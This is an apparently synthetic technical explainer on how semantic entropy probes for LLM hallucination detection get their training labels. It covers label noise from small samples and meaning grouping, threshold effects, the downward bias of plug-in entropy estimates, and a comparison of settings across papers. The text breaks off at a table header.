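# Training Single-Pass Uncertainty Probes on Sampled Answers: Label Errors and Costs

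## How a single-pass uncertainty probe gets its training labels

A single-pass uncertainty probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal state to estimate how uncertain the model is about its answer. It is called single-pass because it needs only the computation the model already does to answer the question. The standard alternative is to have the model answer the same question several more times and measure how much the answers disagree, which multiplies the computation for every question. Training a probe, however, requires questions already labeled with the model's uncertainty. Researchers produce these labels with the procedure the probe is meant to replace: they sample many answers to each training question, group the answers by meaning and compute an entropy. Any mistake in this one-time round of sampling goes into the probe's training data.

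Interest in such probes comes from hallucination, the fluent but false output of language models. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term confabulation for one kind of hallucination, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. Disagreement between repeated answers reveals this kind of error even when the correct answer is unknown.

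### Why researchers sample answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks the next one, so two runs on the same question can end differently. The model thus defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and "uncertainty" here means the spread of that distribution. Entropy puts a number on the spread. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

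H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

in units called nats. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and ln n when n outcomes are equally likely.

The difficulty lies in deciding what counts as an outcome. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate it with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If these are three outcomes, the entropy is 0.94 nats. But two of them mean the same thing, and merging them leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. Most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. The remedy that Kuhn and his co-authors propose, semantic entropy, is the entropy of the distribution over meanings:

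SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x)

Here x is the question, c runs over the possible meanings of an answer, and p(c | x) is the total probability of all wordings that express c.

Nobody can evaluate that sum exactly. A meaning has countless wordings, and the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with their length. What one can do is draw answers from the model and count. If N sampled answers fall into groups of the same meaning (meaning clusters), and nₖ of them are in cluster k, then the observed share nₖ/N stands in for the unknown probability:

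Ĥ = −Σ (nₖ/N) ln (nₖ/N)

Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate, because it plugs observed frequencies into the entropy formula. Farquhar and colleagues call it discrete semantic entropy, and McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) state explicitly that the two are the same in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. A second version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions detect errors about equally well, and the discrete version needs only the answers.

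### Hidden states and probes

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token position. Llama-2-7B, one of the models in the experiments below, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state; the 70-billion-parameter Llama models have 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per hidden state. The hidden state at a position depends on all the text up to that position. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the hidden state at the last layer.

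A probe is a classifier that somebody trains on these vectors to read off a property of interest, while the model itself stays as it is. Researchers were doing this by 2015; Yonatan Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the practice to studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from the vectors for single words. The name comes from Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who attached linear classifiers to each layer of a network in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Linear here means that the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The uncertainty probes in question do this and then squash the sum into a probability:

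p(high uncertainty | h) = σ(w·h + b)

The vector h is the hidden state, w and b are the weights and offset learned in training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Once w and b are known, the probe needs only one multiplication and one addition per number in h, which is far less computation than running the language model. Finding w and b takes more computation, because the training algorithm needs hidden states paired with their entropies, and getting those entropies requires sampling a set of answers to each training question.

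An accuracy probe is trained instead on labels that mark each answer right or wrong. These labels don't require repeated sampling, but unlike entropy labels, they require a reference answer for every question.

### The recipe of Kossen and colleagues

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the method that gives these probes their usual name. A semantic entropy probe is a linear probe that predicts whether semantic entropy is high or low.

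The model first answers each training question once by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable token. From this run, the experimenters store the hidden states at the last token of the prompt and at the second-last token of the answer, which is normally the last piece of content before the end-of-text marker. A probe on the prompt token can flag a question before the model writes anything, but a probe on the answer token can use information from the whole answer and did slightly better.

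The model then answers the same question ten more times, sampling each token at random. The temperature is 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged; higher values make the answers more varied and lower values make them more repetitive. Unlikely tokens are removed by top-K sampling with K = 50, which restricts each draw to the 50 most probable tokens, and top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which restricts it to the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. The entropy of the sampled answers therefore depends on these settings, and the two cut-offs exclude some rare answers.

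The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers count as having the same meaning if each entails the other, meaning that the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other. The procedure takes the answers in order, and the first answer starts a cluster. It compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that cluster, and if it matches no cluster, it starts a new one. The procedure is greedy because it never revisits an assignment. The model that judges entailment is called the grouping model. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues used DeBERTa-Large, a small classifier that sorts sentence pairs into entailment, contradiction and neutral. For full-sentence answers, they prompted GPT-3.5 to judge entailment, showing it the two answers but not the question.

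The plug-in formula then turns the cluster counts into an entropy. Kossen and colleagues' version contains a misprint that could mislead anyone reimplementing the method. It gives a cluster's share as its count divided by K, their symbol for the number of clusters. The divisor should be N, the number of sampled answers, as in the definitions of Farquhar and colleagues and of McCabe and colleagues. The slip is easy to make, since K can also stand for the number of sampled answers, which would make the division correct. The plain-language summary by the authors' research group at Oxford, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), uses K this way.

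The entropy is a number, and logistic regression in its usual form wants a class. Binarization supplies one by means of a threshold γ: a question whose entropy exceeds γ gets the label "high", any other gets "low". Kossen and colleagues choose γ by what they call the best split. Write Hᵢ for the entropy of training question i, a for the mean entropy of the questions below γ, and b for the mean of the rest. The best split is the γ that minimizes

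E(γ) = Σ₍Hᵢ < γ₎ (Hᵢ − a)² + Σ₍Hᵢ ≥ γ₎ (Hᵢ − b)²

In words, it divides the questions into the two groups that are each as tight as possible around their own average. Regression trees use the same rule to choose a split. (The paper also reports trials with an even split and with soft labels, which are targets between 0 and 1 instead of hard classes.)

The last step is to fit w and b by logistic regression. The experimenters used the standard scikit-learn routine, which penalizes large weights by default. They trained on 2,000 pairs of hidden state and entropy for short answers and 1,000 for long ones, from four question-answering datasets: BioASQ (biomedicine), TriviaQA (trivia), NQ Open (real search queries) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, here without the passage). For some of the long-answer experiments, they also dropped training questions whose entropy lay between the 55th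 and 80th percentiles, to separate the low- and high-entropy groups more clearly.

Those training sets are small for the number of weights. For their summary results, Kossen and colleagues concatenated the hidden states of five adjacent layers. This gave the classifier 20,480 inputs and 2,000 training examples for Llama-2-7B, and 40,960 inputs for the 70-billion-parameter models. A linear classifier with more inputs than examples can almost always fit any set of labels, including wrong ones, and only the penalty on large weights limits this.

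### One question, from ten answers to a label

Suppose the question is which river the Boulder Dam stands on, and that of ten sampled answers six name the Colorado (correctly), three the Columbia and one the Missouri. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.307 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.898 nats.

Ten answers that all agree give an entropy of 0, a nine-to-one split gives 0.325, and ten different answers give ln 10 = 2.303, the maximum for ten samples. The misprinted formula would divide by the number of clusters, three, and produce "shares" of 2, 1 and 0.33, with an entropy of −1.02. This entropy cannot be negative, so the error would be easy to spot, at least in this case.

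Whether 0.898 is high or low depends on the other questions in the training set. A toy set of six questions might have entropies of 0, 0.325, 0.898, 1.359, 1.834 and 2.303, all of which ten answers can produce. The threshold could go in any of the five gaps between them.

| Threshold between | Questions labelled low | Questions labelled high | E(γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.325 | 1 | 5 | 2.40 |
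| 0.325 and 0.898 | 2 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 0.898 and 1.359 | 3 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 1.359 and 1.834 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1.834 and 2.303 | 5 | 1 | 2.22 |

The minimum is in the third row. With the threshold at the midpoint of that interval, 1.13, the dam question gets the label "low".

If the same question is placed among easier ones, with entropies of 0, 0, 0, 0.325, 0.898 and 1.359, the best split moves down to between 0.325 and 0.898, where E(γ) is 0.19. The question's label becomes "high", although the question and the model's answers to it have not changed. A binarized label describes a question's entropy relative to the rest of its training set, so "high" may mean different things for two probes trained on different datasets.

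### How to tell whether the probe works

The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it needs no cut-off. A change in class balance alone does not shift it.

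The AUROC reported for an uncertainty probe can measure two different things, depending on which cases count as positive. If the positive cases are questions with a high-entropy label, it measures how well the probe reproduces its teacher score, the sampling-based score from which its labels came. Kossen and colleagues report values between 0.7 and 0.95 on this test, depending on model, dataset and layer. If the positive cases are wrong answers, the AUROC measures how well the probe detects errors. On this second test, full semantic entropy with ten samples averaged 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and task in Farquhar and colleagues' study, against 0.687 for a logistic regression they had trained on hidden states to predict correctness. Kossen and colleagues found that their semantic entropy probes and accuracy probes detect errors about equally well on the datasets they were trained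 on. On datasets new to both, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model, but did not match that of full sampling.

A weakness of fidelity tests is that they score the probe against entropies from the same ten-sample procedure that produced its training labels. Random errors in that procedure lower the score of even a perfect probe, and a probe can score well by reproducing systematic errors.

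A high AUROC also does not show what the probe has learned to detect. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what to conclude from the presence of information in a network. In Kossen and colleagues' results, for example, probes on Llama-2-7B scored very high on BioASQ even at early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because BioASQ contains many yes-no questions. These allow few distinct meanings and so tend to have low entropy, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the form of the question. Another of their experiments is more reassuring. When they added a passage containing the answer to TriviaQA questions, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had never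 trained on questions with passages.

### Sampling error, grouping error and target mismatch

Three different things can come between a probe's label and the fact that a user cares about, which is whether the answer is true.

Sampling error comes from drawing too few answers, and it shrinks as more are drawn. Suppose the model's real distribution for the dam question puts 0.5 on the Colorado, 0.3 on the Columbia, 0.1 on the Missouri and 0.05 on each of two other rivers. The true entropy is 1.24 nats. Ten draws have a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of missing both rare rivers. If they do, and the answers split six, three and one among the other three, the estimated entropy is 0.898 nats. The plug-in estimate tends to be too low because a meaning that never turns up adds nothing to the sum. McCabe and colleagues confirmed this bias at ten samples, using an estimate from a hundred samples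 as the reference.

A grouping error is a wrong judgment about which answers mean the same thing, and drawing more samples does not fix it. Suppose the grouping model fails to match "the Colorado" with "Colorado River" in one of the six cases. The counts become 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the entropy rises to 1.17, above the threshold of 1.13, so the dam question's label changes from low to high. A grouping model can also wrongly merge answers. The two sotorasib answers differ by a single letter, and a model that missed the difference would group them together, giving an entropy of zero. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 judgments per dataset by hand, their entailment classifier agreed with the human labels about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. They also note that with an imperfect classifier, the clusters depend on the order of the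 answers.

The right grouping can be debatable. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch date of a television service, which the model sometimes answered with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers went into separate clusters and the model looked uncertain. The difference is irrelevant for most purposes, but it might matter to a lawyer checking a deadline.

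Target mismatch occurs when the entropy is correct but does not show whether the answer is true. If the model names the Columbia ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0 and the label is "low", but the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address such errors, which include misconceptions a model has absorbed from its training data. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), by Adi Simhi and colleagues, showed that models can hallucinate with high certainty even on questions they have the knowledge to answer. In the experiments of *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of hallucinations on such questions came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Many correct answers in the same experiments had low certainty. High entropy is also no sign of error when a question has many right answers, as in a set assembled by McCabe and colleagues,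 where a single question can have up to 722 acceptable meanings.

Only sampling error and grouping error are errors in the entropy itself. They make up the label noise of a semantic entropy probe, which is the difference between the training label and the value it is meant to record. In principle, more samples and a better grouping model can reduce both. Target mismatch would remain even if the entropy were estimated perfectly. Whether better labels appear to help therefore depends on the test. Scoring a probe against carefully estimated entropies isolates the effect of label noise, but scoring it against correct and incorrect answers mixes all three effects. In that second test, even a large improvement in the labels may barely improve error detection, because the remaining mistakes are ones the model makes consistently.

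## Sample counts, temperatures and grouping models in published probes

Kossen and colleagues used ten answers sampled at temperature 1. Other researchers have trained uncertainty predictors on 16, 20 or 30 answers per question, some sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Their methods for turning answers into labels range from simple text matching to requiring two large language models to agree. Researchers were already training on repeated answers before semantic entropy probes were introduced.

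### Training on repeated answers before 2024

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained language models to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". For each training question, they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and scored each as correct or incorrect. Each score became a separate training example, so a question that the model answered correctly 21 times appeared 21 times with the label "right" and 9 times with the label "wrong".

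This has nearly the same effect as a soft label. If the predictor outputs probability q for a question with r correct answers out of 30, its total training loss on that question is

−[r ln q + (30 − r) ln(1 − q)]

which is 30 times the loss for a single example with the target r/30. The loss is smallest at q = r/30, or 0.7 in the example above. The individual labels are noisy, however, and Kadavath and colleagues found that they needed unusually large training batches because of it. They used batches of 7,680 examples, as many as 256 questions produce with 30 answers each.

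P(IK) is single-pass, since it needs only the question. It isn't a probe in the sense used here, because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the language model itself, which changes its hidden states. Their labels also required a way to check every answer. One of the four training tasks was writing Python functions, for which they used 6,000 functions that came with tests.

Kadavath and colleagues also considered entropy as a sign of a model's ignorance. They sampled 200 answers per question and estimated the entropy over exact wordings, without grouping them by meaning. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, this signal became less useful as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs. They concluded that entropy does not robustly measure whether a model knows the answer. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Kossen and colleagues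 trained probes to predict it in 2024.

### Settings in six papers

Two later papers also train probes on semantic entropy, but for models that draw on outside documents. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) uses the probes in a hallucination detector for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with retrieved documents in its prompt. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that writes a search query, reads the web results and then answers. The paper runs this whole process 20 times per question, so the entropy reflects any variation in the queries and search results as well as in the answers.

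Two other papers replace entropy with a different teacher score. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 answers, groups them by meaning, and presents the groups to the same model as a multiple-choice question with an added "None of the above" option. The teacher score is the probability the model gives to the option containing its original greedy answer. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) uses the share of ten sampled answers graded wrong as its training target. Its probe uses only the hidden states of the prompt and learns how much weight to give each token.

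| Work and date | Model probed | Samples per question | Temperature | Grouping model or grader | Label | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, July 2022 | Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 30 | 1 | Correctness check; tests for code | Binary, one per answer | 6,000 in the code task |
| Kossen and colleagues, June 2024 | Llama-2-7B and 70B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3 Mini | 10 | 1 | DeBERTa-Large (short answers), GPT-3.5 (long answers) | Binary | 2,000 (short), 1,000 (long) |
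| Wang, May 2025 | "LLaMA3-7B", Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Not given | Not given | DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which must agree | Binary | Not given |
| Cao and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B in the main comparison | 16 | 0.5 | DeBERTa-Large | Binary and soft | 6,972 |
| Shi and colleagues, June 2026 | "Qwen-1.5B" | 20 | Not given | Not given | Binary | Not given |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev, June 2026 | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-4-E2B | 10 | 1 | Match with reference answer, by text or by meaning | Soft, compared with binary | Subsets of SQuAD, NQ and HotpotQA |

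The entries in the label column differ in meaning more than they appear to. In the Boulder Dam example, six of the ten sampled answers were correct. The entropy of 0.898 counts as "low" in one training set and "high" in another. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's method gives a label of 0.4, because four of the ten answers are wrong. Under Kadavath and colleagues' method, the same answers would produce six "right" examples and four "wrong" ones. An accuracy probe with one greedy answer per question would probably get the label "correct", since the Colorado is the most common answer.

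Miftakhova and Zaytsev object to that last kind of label, which they say is typical of earlier detectors that work before the model answers. A question the model gets right 60% of the time can receive the same label as one it always gets right.

The table shows which settings are conventional, not whether they are good. Ten samples and temperature 1 appear together in two rows, but this agreement is weak evidence because researchers in the same field read and copy one another. Kossen and colleagues took the number ten from the earlier work of Farquhar and colleagues, and Kossen and Gal worked on both papers. Comparing the papers' AUROC values wouldn't help either. The model, the questions, the label and often the type of probe change between rows along with the number of samples, so a better score could come from any of them. Testing whether a setting matters requires changing it while holding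 the others fixed.

### Inherited and tested settings

Kossen and colleagues tested several parts of their method, including the layer, token position and rule for turning entropy into a label, but they didn't vary the number of samples or the temperature. They describe their top-p and top-K cut-offs as default values. They used one grouping model for short answers and another for long ones, so their experiments can't separate the effects of grouping model and answer length.

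Cao and colleagues tested more settings, varying the number of additional samples from 2 to 16 and the temperature from 0.25 to 1. They also tried grouping with three sizes of DeBERTa and by the similarity of embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text). All of these tests measured how well the teacher score itself separates correct answers from wrong ones. To train probes, they used 16 samples, a temperature of 0.5 and the default grouping model. They justify the temperature by citing earlier papers that found similar settings effective, including Kuhn and colleagues' paper on semantic entropy.

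Tests of the teacher score can't show what happens to a probe trained on it. If a change in temperature raised every question's score by 0.1, the AUROC would stay the same because the order wouldn't change. But any question that moved from 0.45 to 0.55 would cross the fixed threshold of 0.5 that Cao and colleagues use for their binary labels, so the probe would train on different labels.

Temperature also changes the quantity the label is meant to record. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probability of each next token and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the dam example, the model's real probabilities for the five rivers were 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. If the answers differ in only one token, a temperature of 0.5 turns these into about 0.70, 0.25, 0.03, 0.007 and 0.007. The exact semantic entropy falls from 1.24 to 0.77 nats. More samples would not close this gap, because the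 two temperatures define different distributions.

Cao and colleagues trained a semantic entropy probe as a baseline. They built its labels from 16 samples at temperature 0.5 and trained it on nearly 7,000 questions with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Kossen and colleagues used a different sample count, temperature and number of questions, and an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights but usually doesn't remove them. The two probes share a name and a general method, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

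Miftakhova and Zaytsev justify sampling at temperature 1 on the grounds that the answers then follow the model's own distribution, so the share of wrong answers is an unbiased estimate of the model's probability of error. They also prove that no other unbiased estimate based on the same graded answers has a smaller variance.

The proof doesn't establish that ten answers are enough. If the model is wrong half the time, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.25/N), which is 0.16 for ten answers and 0.09 for the 30 that Kadavath and colleagues used. The proof also assumes that the grading is correct. Miftakhova and Zaytsev adopt a rule based on Kuhn and colleagues' evaluation, which accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer. Otherwise, the answer must pass two similarity thresholds, one for shared word sequences (ROUGE-L above 0.6) and one for meaning (above 0.85 according to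 an entailment model). If the reference answer were "Colorado", the rule would accept "not the Colorado but the Columbia". Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested the label type by training the same kind of probe on binary and soft labels, and they compared the error rate with other soft targets.

### Settings missing from the papers

Wang's paper has the most serious gaps. It doesn't report how many answers went into each entropy, the sampling temperature, or how many questions were used to train the probes. It does describe the grouping step in detail, including the prompt, which, unlike Kossen and colleagues' prompt, shows the question alongside the two answers.

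Wang reports only one decoding method, beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step. It involves no random draws, so repeating it on the same prompt gives the same result. The varied answers must therefore have come from another procedure, unless Wang used several candidates from a single search as the sample.

Wang's formula for estimating the entropy is also a problem because it divides the usual sum by the number of clusters. By that formula, the dam question scores 0.898/3 = 0.30 and a question with ten different answers scores 2.303/10 = 0.23, so the model would look less uncertain when it never repeated itself. Wang's appendix refers simply to discrete entropy, so the code may well use the standard formula, but the paper doesn't make this clear. The model is listed as "LLaMA3-7B", which is probably the 8-billion-parameter version, since Meta released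 Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, not 7.

Shi and colleagues report the number of samples and the correct entropy formula. Their appendix on the experiments describes removing differences in capitalization and punctuation before grouping the answers, but omits the grouping model, the temperature, the entropy threshold and the number of questions. "Qwen-1.5B" is also ambiguous, since more than one generation of Qwen models includes a version of that size. Even with all of these settings, a replication could get different entropies, because the agent relies on a web search service whose results can change.

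The better-documented papers leave smaller questions open. Kossen and colleagues collected 2,000 short-answer training examples "across tasks", which could mean 2,000 in total or 2,000 from each dataset. They also describe their test on unfamiliar datasets in two incompatible ways. In one description, each probe trains on a single dataset and is tested on the others, while in the other, it trains on every dataset except the one used for testing. The amount of training data per probe depends on which description is correct.

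It is unclear how Cao and colleagues handled the soft labels. They report fitting their probes with scikit-learn's logistic regression, which accepts only discrete classes as targets. The usual workaround is to enter each question twice, once as "high" and once as "low", and weight the copies by the soft label. They don't say in their implementation notes whether they did this.

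## Why a small sample gives a wrong entropy label

Even with a perfect grouping model, the entropy labels would contain errors, because ten answers give limited information about the distribution they were sampled from. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) proves that the entropy estimate approaches the true value as the number of texts grows, but an estimate from ten texts can be far from it.

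Suppose the answers are drawn independently and grouped by meaning without error. The model can express S different meanings, with probabilities p₁ to p_S, and the experimenter draws N answers.

### The average estimate is too low

If a model's answer to a question is equally likely to have either of two meanings, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Two sampled answers agree half the time, giving a plug-in estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving 0.693. The average estimate is 0.347, half the true value, even though the observed share of each meaning is correct on average.

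An entropy label computed from a small sample is too low on average. The answer shares in the sample fluctuate by chance, and entropy is a concave function of those shares, meaning that its graph bends downward. Fluctuations that make the shares more uneven lower the entropy by more than equal fluctuations in the other direction raise it. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) give a short proof in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* using Jensen's inequality, the general rule for averages of concave functions.

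Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, writes the average shortfall exactly, as the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed shares and the true probabilities:

H − E[Ĥ] = E[ Σ (nₖ/N) ln((nₖ/N)/pₖ) ]

The divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, so the plug-in estimate is too low on average unless all the model's possible answers have the same meaning.

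An approximation shows how large the shortfall is. When N is large, each term contributes about (nₖ/N − pₖ)²/(2pₖ). The share of a meaning in N draws has variance pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N, so the average contribution is (1 − pₖ)/(2N). Adding up the S contributions, with probabilities that sum to 1, gives

average shortfall ≈ (S − 1)/(2N)

This result goes back to a 1955 note by George Miller. Paninski also gives an upper limit that holds for any sample size, ln(1 + (S − 1)/N), and a formula for the exact average. The formula sums over every possible count of each meaning, weighting each count's contribution to the entropy by its binomial probability. For ten samples, the formula gives the following values.

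| Probabilities of the meanings | True entropy | Average estimate | Shortfall | (S − 1)/(2N) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.267 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Boulder Dam: 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.238 | 1.021 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 20 meanings, 0.05 each | 2.996 | 2.015 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.06 |

The shortfall depends mainly on the number of meanings, so small samples make confident and uncertain questions look more alike. The true entropies in the first and last rows differ by 2.67 nats, but the average estimates differ by only 1.75.

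Paninski proved that each additional sample reduces the average shortfall, and by the approximation above, doubling N roughly halves it. The shortfall can shrink more slowly if a question has a long tail of rare answers. For probabilities that fall off as a power of their rank, *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) gives a bound on the shortfall that shrinks more slowly than 1/N. For example, if the k-th most common meaning has a probability proportional to 1/k², the bound shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

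### The ceiling and the unseen meanings

The plug-in estimate from N answers can't exceed ln N, which is 2.303 nats for ten answers. If a question's answers have 20 equally likely meanings, the true entropy is 2.996 nats, so any ten answers give an estimate at least 0.69 nats too low.

The approximation (S − 1)/(2N) works only when the sample is large enough for every meaning to turn up several times. With 100 equally likely meanings and 10 samples, the true entropy is 4.605 and the formula gives a shortfall of 4.95, which would make the average estimate negative. The upper limit on the shortfall still holds, at 2.39.

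The ceiling alone does little harm to a binary label. If a question's answers have 20 or 100 equally likely meanings, the estimated entropy will be too low but usually still well above the threshold. The ceiling matters more if the label is the estimate itself, because very uncertain and extremely uncertain questions then get nearly the same value.

Meanings that never appear in the sample account for much of the shortfall. Their combined probability is the missing mass, a quantity that ecologists also need when they estimate how many species a limited catch has left out. As McCabe and Huang (2026) explain in *SENECA*, its expected value is

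Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)^N

since (1 − pₖ)^N is the chance that N draws all miss meaning k. For the dam question, the expected missing mass at ten samples is 0.10. For 20 equally likely meanings it is 0.60, so the next answer would more likely than not be one that hasn't appeared yet.

A small sample can miss meanings even when the question isn't unusually open. McCabe and colleagues consider a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of a meaning is inversely proportional to its rank. With ten samples and more than four meanings, the expected number of unseen meanings is at least one. A sample can also miss a common meaning by chance. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, point out that ordinary sampling finds answers with different meanings only by luck. In the dam example, the Columbia has a probability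 of 0.3, but about 3% of ten-answer samples don't include it.

### Why no formula removes the bias

Adding (S − 1)/(2N) to the plug-in estimate does not reliably correct it, because S, the number of possible meanings, is unknown. Replacing S with the number of observed clusters makes the correction too small when the sample misses many meanings. For example, ten identical answers form one cluster, so the correction is zero.

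Paninski proved that no formula for estimating entropy from N sampled answers is unbiased for every distribution. An estimator assigns a number to each possible sequence of N answers, and the probability of a sequence is the product of its answers' probabilities pₖ. The estimator's average is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the number assigned to its sequence, so it is a polynomial in the pₖ. Entropy contains logarithms and isn't a polynomial, so the estimator's average can't equal it for every distribution.

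The proof does not rule out an estimator that is unbiased for one particular distribution. *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (2021) constructs such estimators with finite variance, which many had thought impossible. But finding the right settings requires knowing the exact distribution, and anyone who knew that could calculate the entropy directly.

Another of Paninski's results is that an estimator that never exceeds ln S, the largest possible entropy for S meanings, must underestimate the entropy of some distributions on average, unless it ignores the sampled answers. Suppose its average were never too low. When all S meanings are equally likely, the true entropy is ln S, so the average could be high enough only if the estimator returned ln S for every sample, whatever the answers were.

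Reducing the bias also tends to increase the scatter. Grassberger notes in *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings* that pushing the bias toward zero at a fixed sample size requires large terms that cancel one another, which increases the statistical errors. Several corrected estimators are still more accurate overall, but no correction makes ten answers as informative as the full distribution.

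### One confident question, sampled ten times

A single label can be far from the average. Suppose a model expresses one meaning with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, so the true entropy is 0.325 nats. All ten answers have the more common meaning with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the estimate is then zero, as it would be if the model were certain. The answers split nine to one with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and the estimate is then exactly right. In the remaining 26% of cases, the less common meaning appears at least twice, and the estimate is almost always 0.5 or more. The average over all these outcomes is the 0.267 in the table above.

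An estimate of zero is thus weaker evidence of certainty than it appears. A model that gives its main answer with probability 0.74 will still give it ten times in a row about 5% of the time. If the other 0.26 belongs to a single alternative, the true entropy is 0.57. Resampling the ten answers, a common way to put error bars on an estimate, can't reveal this error, because every resample of ten identical answers also has an entropy of zero. Paninski warns more generally that error bars based on resampling or on the scatter of the data can be far too narrow. In his simulation with 500 equally likely outcomes, the estimates from different samples were close together but far below the true value.

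Whether bias or scatter is larger depends on the number of meanings, S. For large N, the variance of the plug-in estimate is about σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of −ln p across the model's answers. For two meanings with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the exact standard deviation at ten samples is 0.15 nats, nearly three times the bias, which is an average shortfall of 0.05 nats. As S increases, the shortfall soon becomes the larger error. It grows in proportion to S − 1, whereas the variance bound in *Adaptive Estimation of Shannon Entropy* (2015) grows only as the logarithm of S times the entropy. For 20 equally likely meanings at ten samples, the shortfall is 0.98 nats, by far the larger part of the error.

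### From a wrong number to a wrong label

Binarization removes some of these errors and magnifies others. With a threshold of 0.45 nats, the question with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 should get the label "low". An estimate of zero gives the same label, so the label is still correct in the 35% of cases where all ten answers agree. But an estimate of 0.5 gives the label "high", so a moderate error in the estimate produces the wrong label.

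If a question's answers have two possible meanings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the true entropy is 0.611 and the correct label is "high". The estimated entropy depends only on the share of sampled answers in the smaller cluster. If that share is less than 16.6%, the estimate falls below 0.45 and the label comes out "low".

For ten samples, that means no answers or one. If k is the number of answers with the 0.3 meaning, its probability is

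P(k) = C(N, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of N. The chance of k = 0 is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.0282, and the chance of k = 1 is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or 0.1211. The label is also "low" if the 0.3 meaning happens to take nine or all ten of the answers, which adds 0.0001. The total is 0.149, so about 15% of ten-sample labels for this question are wrong. The same steps for other sample sizes give the following results.

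| Samples | Largest split labelled "low" (estimate) | Next split, labelled "high" (estimate) | Chance of a wrong label |
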